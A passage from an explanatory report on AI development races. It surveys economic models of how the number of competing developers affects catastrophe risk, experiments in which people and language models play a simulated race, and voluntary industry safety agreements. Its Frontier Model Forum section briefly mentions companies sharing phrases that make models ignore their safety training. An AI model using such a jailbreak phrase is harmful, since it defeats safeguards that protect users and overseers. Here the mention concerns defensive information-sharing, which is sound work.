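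again with a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful. A strong team will probably win anyway, so extra risk mostly threatens a victory it already expects. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose from being reckless. The most capable team still wins, because its extra precautions never use up its whole advantage.

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the winner's capability averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.83 with five. The formula divides these by 1.5 and 3, which gives average safety levels of 0.44 and 0.28. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 56 to 72 per cent.

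If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Victory is then worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays only if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > Δ / e. The leader can therefore choose s = Δ / e, up to full safety, without tempting the second team to overtake. More teams crowd the top of the field and shrink the average lead, from 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five when μ = 1. The risk rises from 42 to 67 per cent.

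Epoch's scores can illustrate this. In September 2026 Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress. Suppose full safety required three extra months of testing. Anthropic's lead would then be 0.23 of that time, and with e = 0.5 it would choose a safety level of about 0.46. Without OpenAI, its closest competitor would have been Moonshot, more than four months behind, so Anthropic could have done all the testing. This is only an illustration, because the margin of error on the scores is larger than Anthropic's lead.

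The formulas give the following risks of disaster for e = 0.5:

| What teams know | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| No capabilities | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 9.7% | 21.9% |

There are no reliable estimates of μ or e for real AI companies, so the directions in the table mean more than the percentages.

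### Why five teams can be safer than two

When μ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five more than halves the risk. A team takes full precautions if its capability is at least e × (n − 1) + 1, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. A disaster is possible only if every team falls short of that level, because otherwise the winner is fully safe.

With two teams, each has a 30 per cent chance of falling below 1.5, so both do in 0.3² = 9 per cent of races. The winner of such a race causes a disaster a third of the time on average, so the overall risk is 3.0 per cent. With five teams, each has a 60 per cent chance of falling below 3, so all five do in 0.6⁵ = 7.8 per cent of races. The winner then causes a disaster a sixth of the time, so the overall risk is 1.3 per cent.

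Adding teams makes each one less careful, but also raises the chance that at least one is strong enough to win safely. At μ = 1, no team can reach the level at which it would take full precautions, so the loss of care outweighs this benefit.

Armstrong and colleagues say that extra teams lower the risk instead of raising it when capability matters more, but by their formula this is true only up to a point. At μ = 5, the risk falls to about 1.25 per cent with four teams, then rises as more teams join. The counts of two, six and ten frontier developers would give risks of 3.0, 1.7 and 17 per cent. With ten teams, a team would need a capability of 5.5 to take full precautions, which is more than any team can have.

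### Why information can add to the danger

Teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because they cannot tell when recklessness would help them win. Teams that learn they are weak take fewer precautions, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. When μ is large, public information is more dangerous than private information, because with public information a disaster requires only that the two best teams be close in capability, while with private information it requires every team to be weak.

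Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on how much luck is involved. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. They instead gave two competing states, with scores k₁ and k₂, these odds:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because a small lead raised the chance of winning by more.

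Public information was riskier than private information only in decisive races. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the switch came at about m = 6. When luck matters more, a leader gains little by cutting precautions to stay ahead of a close rival, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. Even in a fully decisive race, where the highest score always wins, private information can be riskier, as it is in the table's examples with μ = 1. Having no information was at least as safe as having private information at every level of decisiveness.

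Emery-Xu and colleagues compare these results with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable public information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close competitor and made the United States hurry its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The missile build-up was also largely a race for quantity, whereas the model concerns developing a new technology.

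AI companies fall between the private and public cases. They can test one another's released models but not unreleased ones, and each decides what to disclose. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped others repair the software, but competitors also learned from it how far Anthropic had got.

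*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma. In the model, a competitor may speed up after a warning, and more advanced developers stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a competitor catches up. There is no proof that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding still finds that voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall if preventing accidents is the developer's only reason to give them.

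### If teams can respond to one another

The finding about information also depends on each team making a single choice. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead describes a race of many rounds, in which teams that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback. Over many rounds, a team can also watch and respond to its rivals.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms, although a larger number could change where that point lies. If firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a long enough delay, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Shortening the delay doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait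 for the other to stop first.

In a second model of the race, firms can slow down and speed up again, but each sees the other's progress only when the other releases a new AI model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that at intermediate levels of risk, both firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough. With a longer delay, one firm could build up a lasting lead before the other noticed. Information about rivals makes this race safer because teams that move repeatedly can use it to catch others cutting corners, whereas a team that moves only once can use it only to decide whether cutting corners is worthwhile.

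The number of teams would then matter partly because it affects monitoring. Two developers have one relationship to watch, while ten have 45.

### The other assumptions

If precautions never lowered a team's score, no team would have a reason to cut them and the number of teams wouldn't matter. In the model, full safety lowers a team's score by 1 point. Halving that loss has the same effect as doubling μ. With five teams, no information and the values used earlier (μ = 1 and e = 0.5), halving it would reduce the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Some precautions may even help a company, since a reliable AI system is easier to sell. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

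The assumption that all teams have equal enmity matters less for the general result, but it hides which teams are dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the only enmity that matters is the other teams' enmity towards the leader. If the second team is 0.2 behind and its enmity is 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, but if its enmity is 1, the leader can choose only 0.2. A trailing team that doesn't mind the leader's success adds no danger, however close it is. Similarly, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

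The model also gives the whole prize to one winner. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine an agreement that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. This lowers enmity, because losing matters less. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every team values the donated money at 80 per cent of what it would be worth as its own profit. By their formula, an enmity of 0.5 falls to

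0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.28

With five teams, no information and μ = 1, the risk falls from 60 to 28 per cent if everyone trusts the winner to pay. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also models a race to a final goal, but adds a benefit in every round. The teams share this benefit in proportion to their speed, so slower teams earn something too.

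Adding teams becomes more dangerous if losing teams can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. With two teams, no information, μ = 1, e = 0.5 and the higher score always winning, this lowers safety from 1 to 0.75. Each team bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes less care. The safety advantage of five teams over two at μ = 5 would probably disappear, because it depends on the weak, reckless teams losing and never using their AI.

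The model fixes the number of teams in advance, but real companies choose whether to enter. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, so that too few enter. Other firms may persist when they shouldn't. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the number of firms passes a threshold, they all race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

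The 2013 model can also show when another team would want to enter the race. Suppose two teams are racing with no information and μ = 1, and a third is deciding whether to join. If all three have enmity 0.5, the third team's expected payoff from staying out is 0.5, because one of the other two will win with full safety. If it joins, every team's safety falls to 0.67 and its expected payoff is only 0.44, so it would rather stay out, even if joining is free. If enmity is 0.8, its expected payoff is 0.125 from staying out and 0.19 from joining, so it joins, and a fourth team would gain by joining too. Higher enmity therefore makes each team less careful and also brings more teams into the race.

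## Newer race models and experiments with human players

In the 2013 race model, each team chooses a safety level, and more safety means slower development. Economists have since looked more closely at what developers give up to be careful and who suffers if they aren't. Their models differ on whether having more developers makes a catastrophe more likely. Researchers have also paid people to play a simplified AI race in pairs, to see whether competition leads them to take the risks that theory predicts.

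### Racing towards a loss

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Work on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while work on safety lowers the probability of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

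Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth $50 billion to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion, whoever caused it. If the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent, building AGI is worth

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10

or a loss of $10 billion. But if a rival builds an equally dangerous AGI, the firm expects to lose 0.4 × 100 = $40 billion. A firm that expects someone to succeed would therefore rather win the race, although it would most like nobody to run it. With these numbers the winner breaks even at a risk of one third, so the critical number of firms is the one at which competition pushes the risk past a third.

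Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, gives the same reason in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out of the race, so they may as well try to win. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why some company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. Common rules would relieve the pressure on their own firms. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, offers a similar explanation for why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

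The critical number also affects which policies work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money or computing power on safety. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and safer in one with many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, so a government could easily choose the wrong policy.

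Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find two other possible remedies. If one firm can convincingly promise to go slower, its rivals slow down too, and all may end up better off. A government could also fund a developer that puts safety before speed, offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. Such a developer would probably have to be a serious competitor to have much effect on the others. The public and non-profit models of 2025 and 2026, such as Switzerland's Apertus, were too far behind to have that effect.

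### How long a lab is willing to wait

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much a month's delay would have to improve safety before a lab (his word for a developer) would accept it. In his model, labs go through a dangerous period that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable. The rest goes to customers.

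Gan measures danger by the hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe would occur. Hazard adds up over time. If the total is H, then

probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−H)

so a total of 1.39 means a probability of 75 per cent. Going slower affects H in two opposite ways. A lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge matters more, because a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds.

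A lab accepts another month's delay if slowing down lowers total hazard, per month of delay, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by coming a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent. The contest sensitivity κ (kappa) describes how much a head start helps a lab win commercial leadership, which is the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Finally, π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the labs will be worth at the end:

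π = Π / (Π + N × B)

where Π is the value of the prize and B is what each lab is worth without it. Gan makes Π three times B, so π is 0.5 with three labs.

The hurdle comes from comparing what a lab loses by waiting with what it gains. A month's delay costs the lab r in discounting and κ × (N − 1) × π / N in lost chances of the prize. In return, a delay by one lab removes only one Nth of the hazard that would disappear if they all waited. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula. For three labs, the hurdle in per cent is

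3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25

which means that the month must lower H by about 0.083. If a common rule slowed all three labs together, none would lose ground to the others, and the delay would remove all of the hazard instead of a third. The hurdle would then be only r, which is 33 times lower.

| Situation | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
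|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A fifth lab would make no difference, because four labs already spend everything outside their safety budgets on capability.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The row for three racing labs is therefore an assumption, and only the other rows are results. If the race between three labs carries a risk of 25 per cent instead, their hurdle is 1.7 per cent and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. If the dangerous period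 would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ leads labs to spend half their computing power on capability, as Gan assumes they do.

Labs race in this model because they want the prize and because much of the harm from their speed falls on others. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If labs still competed for the prize but each took into account all the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. The prize seems to matter more here, but the harm to others matters more in the version with a 25 per cent risk.

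Bigger safety budgets reduce risk far more when labs also follow a common rule on speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety budget to 25 per cent, the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. With the same budget and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent. He therefore doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026, which deals with safety checks and not speed, to slow the race.

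### What one more lab adds to the danger

In Gan's main version, total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs if they all go at the same speed. Each of two labs causes half of it and each of four causes a quarter. Adding a lab therefore reduces the hazard that every other lab takes into account. One could equally assume that each lab's AI is as dangerous as before, however many others there are. The hurdle is then

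3 × r + 3 × κ × (1 − 1/N) × π

where 3 is the number of labs in the original scenario. This gives 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each one becomes more careful, because the prize is a shrinking part of what the labs have to lose. Total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, since there are more of them to cause a catastrophe.

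Ten developers were within a year of the best model in September 2026. Extending the formula to ten labs gives a hurdle of about 5.4 per cent. Each lab would go only slightly faster than in the two-lab race in the table, but their combined risk would be more than 90 per cent.

In Gan's model, labs also bring their own computing power, while in Bueno de Mesquita's, firms share a fixed pool. The real industry has some of both, since a new developer that rents chips during a shortage takes them from somebody else, but its investors' money also helps pay for new data centres.

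Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before he worked with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. His players each decide how few restrictions to put on a new technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, but above some unknown level of power it destroys everyone. Only the least restricted technology matters for the risk. If nothing goes wrong, a player with power x wins with probability

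x^α / (the sum of x^α over all players)

where α describes how strongly power decides the contest. A single developer would be fairly careful and two rivals would be reckless, but further rivals can make everyone more careful again.

Polborn's condition for an equilibrium shows why. The temptation to loosen restrictions, compared with the loss that a player risks by doing so, is proportional to

α × v × (N − 1) / (N × (N + v))

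where v is the value of winning if a catastrophe costs 1. If v is 0.1, this comes to 0.024 × α with two players, 0.016 × α with five and 0.009 × α with ten. If v is 10, it rises from 0.42 × α with two players to 0.54 × α with four, and is still 0.45 × α with ten. Two is therefore the worst number of players only if winning is worth less than avoiding a catastrophe. That is a reasonable assumption if the catastrophe is human extinction, though less so if it is an accident that the industry would survive.

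In Polborn's model, a player who goes further than the rest raises the risk for everyone and would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe, however many rivals there are. With more rivals, the same step also adds less to the player's chance of winning. In the main version of Gan's model, by contrast, each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the danger as others join.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how alike the developers' systems are. If every advanced AI becomes uncontrollable at about the same level of power, the outcome depends only on the most reckless developer, as Polborn assumes. If each system has its own faults, every additional developer adds to the risk. Language models share many of their mistakes but far from all of them, so the truth is probably somewhere in between.

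### Publishing findings and slowing down alone

If every lab published its findings about capability immediately, the race in Gan's model would end. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so no lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research would also bring forward every lab's arrival and raise the hazard for everyone. A lab deciding whether to do more research would therefore weigh all the added hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner, as it would under a common rule. Its hurdle would fall to 0.25 per cent and, in the three-lab scenario, the risk would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

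Gan lists several ways real releases fall short of this. Labs publish after a delay, and with his value of κ, a six-month head start would still multiply a lab's odds by about 1.6. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry again. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can use whatever the labs publish.

New developers can also use openly released work, as Thinking Machines did with DeepSeek's design. Openness can therefore add competitors, while Gan keeps their number fixed. Gan also has in mind much more openness than releasing a model's weights, since others can't learn from the weights what the developer has discovered since.

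A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power and the other two are free to respond, those two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three.

The number of labs affects whether rivals slow down at all. When all the labs are level and one of them slows down a little, Gan finds that the others slow down too if

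Π / B > N × (N − 2)

and speed up if the prize is smaller than this. The restraint of one lab improves the others' chances of winning. A lab with few rivals then has a good chance already and gains less from more speed, while a lab with many rivals still has a small chance and gains more. If the prize is worth three times B, a single rival slows down, two rivals don't react, and three would want to speed up. With ten labs, the prize would have to be worth more than 80 times B for the others to follow. This makes the promises that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors recommend look less dependable in a crowded field.

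Distrust also makes restraint harder. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each like to stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other would never stop. Both firms race until disaster if the suspicion is strong enough, but they will probably stop if they trust each other enough.

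Their model has only two firms, but trust should be harder to reach with more. If each rival is 95 per cent likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others, a firm with nine rivals can be only 63 per cent (0.95⁹) confident that all of them are willing.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Choi and colleagues study when firms release a product that may be unsafe. In their model, two firms each choose between releasing now and testing privately until the next period. A firm that releases now learns whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't, but must pay for part of the harm. If only one firm releases early, it keeps a larger share of the market afterwards.

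Competition can make both firms release too early. Suppose a firm that releases early loses an expected $2 million in the first period, after counting its sales and the harm it may have to pay for. Suppose also that private tests would show for certain whether the product is safe. The firms would earn the most in total if both waited. But if only one waits and both products turn out to be safe, the firm that released early takes $3 million of the other's later profit.

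Firms that would otherwise wait can end up racing if their products are similar. If the products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are safe is 80 per cent, the firm that goes first expects to take 0.8 × $3 million = $2.4 million. That is more than the $2 million cost, so both firms release at once, neither gets ahead, and each loses $2 million. If the products are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, both are safe only 64 per cent of the time. The firm that goes first then expects to take only 0.64 × $3 million = $1.92 million, which is less than the cost, so both firms wait.

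Unreliable tests can have the opposite effect. If the products are alike, a firm learns more about its own product from a rival's release than from its own tests. Each firm would like the other to release first, and one or both may wait even though they would earn more in total if both released. For a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when the danger is low and hold back too much when it is higher. When it is higher still, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated.

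The models by Gan and Bueno de Mesquita include no such waiting, because nobody would be left to learn from a rival's catastrophe. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can withdraw a bad product before it does more damage, so the model suits a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice better than an AI that nobody can switch off. It also has only two firms, so it can't show what a third would change.

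### How people play an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play against each other online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more each round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

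The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The company with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, or split them in a tie. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between three groups.

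| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People acted about as safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, although the researchers had predicted that they would act more safely at 90 per cent. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task before the race, also did not predict how often they acted unsafely.

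The researchers found no significant difference between the groups after allowing for nationality and other characteristics. Before this adjustment, the 10 per cent group made more unsafe choices than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers had added this group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two.

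The maximum risk may have mattered so little because it hardly affects a player who aims for a narrow win. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The player can expect (100 + 8 + 2.4) × 0.9 ≈ 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and splitting the prize.

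When these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals' choices. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe choice by the rival more than doubled the odds that a participant would be unsafe in the next round. The effect was smaller in the analysis they had planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs. For a participant who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds by about a third, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

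The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to be unsafe, is weaker. Four versions of the main analysis accounted for position in the race. People who were ahead were significantly safer in only one of them, and only after a round in which both players had been safe. In two others, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though not significantly so. Position is also hard to separate from habit, since players get ahead by making unsafe choices. The idea is still plausible, because people in other contest experiments have often taken greater risks when they had little chance of winning.

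### Evolutionary models of the race

Han and colleagues have studied AI races since 2019 with evolutionary models. Players in these models don't work out the best strategy. They copy others who earn more, and now and then they switch at random. If strategy A earns f_A and strategy B earns f_B, a player using B who compares the two switches to A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (f_A − f_B)))

With a large β, players almost always copy the better strategy. With β near zero, they might as well toss a coin.

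Fernández Domingos and Han built such a model of their experiment, using four strategies. Players could always be safe, always be unsafe, or copy the rival's last choice after starting either safe or unsafe. With β = 2, always being unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent the best strategy is to start unsafe and then copy, and at 90 per cent it is to start safe and then copy. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) give the resulting predictions as 99, 98 and 2 per cent unsafe choices at the three risk levels.

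People were much less extreme and hardly responded to the difference between 60 and 90 per cent. The best-fitting version of the model has β = 0.01 and frequent random switching, so it matches the experiment largely by adding noise. This is only weak support for the idea that these strategies explain what people did.

### Language models and larger races

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. People were unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and the three Gemini models were unsafe between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

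A model can match the human average without playing like a person. The researchers sorted all the games into 11 common patterns of play and found every pattern among the people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Language models also follow instructions about how bold to be. Changing a single description in the prompt from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company could therefore get almost any result it wanted from such a simulation by changing the prompt.

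It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

The same researchers ran races with three, four and five companies, but with no human players. Two small OpenAI models played all the parts.

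| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. Even if one had, the cause would be uncertain, because the payoffs changed too. These races use a formula from Han and colleagues' earlier work. If k of N companies are safe in a round, a safe company earns

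4 / (k + 1.5 × (N − k)) − 1

and an unsafe one earns 1.5 × 4 / (k + 1.5 × (N − k)). When everyone is safe, each company earns 4/N − 1. That is 1 unit with two companies, 0.33 with three, nothing with four and a loss of 0.2 with five. Adding companies therefore makes safety less profitable as well as adding rivals. Pham and colleagues accept that their results cannot isolate the effect of numbers.

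### Where the models agree and what nobody has measured

In all the models of catastrophe, competing developers take more risk than they would if they decided together. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model assumes that safety reduces speed or power and that speed or power wins a prize, which makes some racing almost certain. In Choi and colleagues' model, where firms can learn from one another's mistakes, competition can also make them too slow.

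The models differ much more on what happens when there are already two developers and others join them.

| Model | What determines the risk | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms divide a fixed pool of resources | Risk rises |
| Gan, main version | Hazards of all labs, with a smaller part from each as labs join | Each lab is less careful and risk rises |
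| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | Hazards of all labs added together | Beyond three, each lab is more careful, but total risk rises in the cases tested |
| Polborn, small prize | The least restricted technology | Risk falls |
| Polborn, large prize | The least restricted technology | Risk rises at first, then falls |

On balance, more developers probably mean more risk, because Polborn's exception applies only if extra systems add no danger of their own. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has measured the value of the prize, the advantage of a head start or the hazard that each developer adds, and the catastrophe in question has never happened.

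Evidence about real developers would help but is hard to get. One could compare how long developers test a model when few rivals are close behind and when many are. But models have become far more capable as the number of close rivals has risen, so either could explain a change in testing time. It would be easier to run experiments in which people play races with two, five and ten companies, keeping the reward for safe development the same.

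## Safety agreements between AI companies

In most race models, developers would do better if they could all agree to take more care. AI companies have made several voluntary safety agreements since 2016, each with between four and about a hundred members. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are worse than small ones at providing things that benefit all their members, which is a reason to expect more from the smaller agreements.

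### Olson's argument about group size

A member who pays for a shared good bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. If the good is worth V to the group, costs C, and gives one member a share F of the benefit, that member will pay for it alone only if

F × V > C

Suppose a joint centre for testing AI models would cost $15 million and save its users $120 million in total. If six companies shared the savings equally, each would save $20 million, so any of them would rather pay for the whole centre than go without it. If twenty companies shared the savings equally, each would save only $6 million, so none would pay for the centre alone, and each could hope that the others would pay for it.

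Groups are more likely to fund a shared centre when their members differ in size. OpenAI had 19 of the 90 credits for notable models in Stanford HAI's 2025 chart. A company with that share of the benefit would gain about $25 million, and would still pay for the centre even if 19 other companies used it. Olson noticed that in such groups the largest members often pay for benefits that the rest share.

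Monitoring also becomes harder as more companies join an agreement. A group of n companies contains n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so six companies form 15 pairs and twenty form 190. Members of a small group are more likely to notice when one of them stops contributing.

Later writers objected that a member's benefit doesn't always shrink as the group grows. If an agreement prevents a catastrophe, each company gains as much with fifty partners as with five. For AI safety, this weakens Olson's point about shrinking benefits but not his point about monitoring. A common inspector could help with monitoring, since twenty companies would need twenty inspections instead of each having to watch the other nineteen.

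### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The companies gave half the seats on its board to outsiders. Members endorsed general principles, such as opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights, but nobody checked whether they complied.

The Partnership on AI grew to about a hundred organisations, including universities, news organisations and campaign groups. It has published guidance on releasing large models and started a public database of AI incidents. There is less evidence that it has influenced developers. Baidu, the first Chinese member, joined in 2018 and left in 2020. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 and said it had not seen the partnership change the attitudes of member companies. Because its members were so varied, the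 partnership was better suited to discussion than to binding promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour in new models before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated material, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

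The government set up no body to check on the companies, so academics did it later. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a scoring scheme and applied it in 2025 to what the 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

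A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may guard its weights well without saying how, since a description could help thieves. But an agreement among rivals depends on each being able to see that the others are complying, and most of the companies gave their rivals no evidence that they were keeping this commitment.

The membership also soon became outdated. Most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft within eight months. xAI, which had announced its formation nine days before the ceremony, did not take part and soon became a frontier developer.

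### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House ceremony, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that build frontier models can be members. The forum publishes advice on testing and security. It also created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research with several charitable donors.

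In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in AI models and ways of exploiting them, attacks on developers or their systems, and dangerous capabilities that a developer discovers in a model. For instance, if one company finds a phrase that makes its model ignore safety training, it can warn the others, whose models may well have the same weakness. A company gives up little by sharing a warning and may receive one in return, so this cooperation should survive even among companies that distrust one another.

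Members keep the exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they share. The third kind of information is the most awkward to share because it can reveal a developer's progress, as Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview did.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

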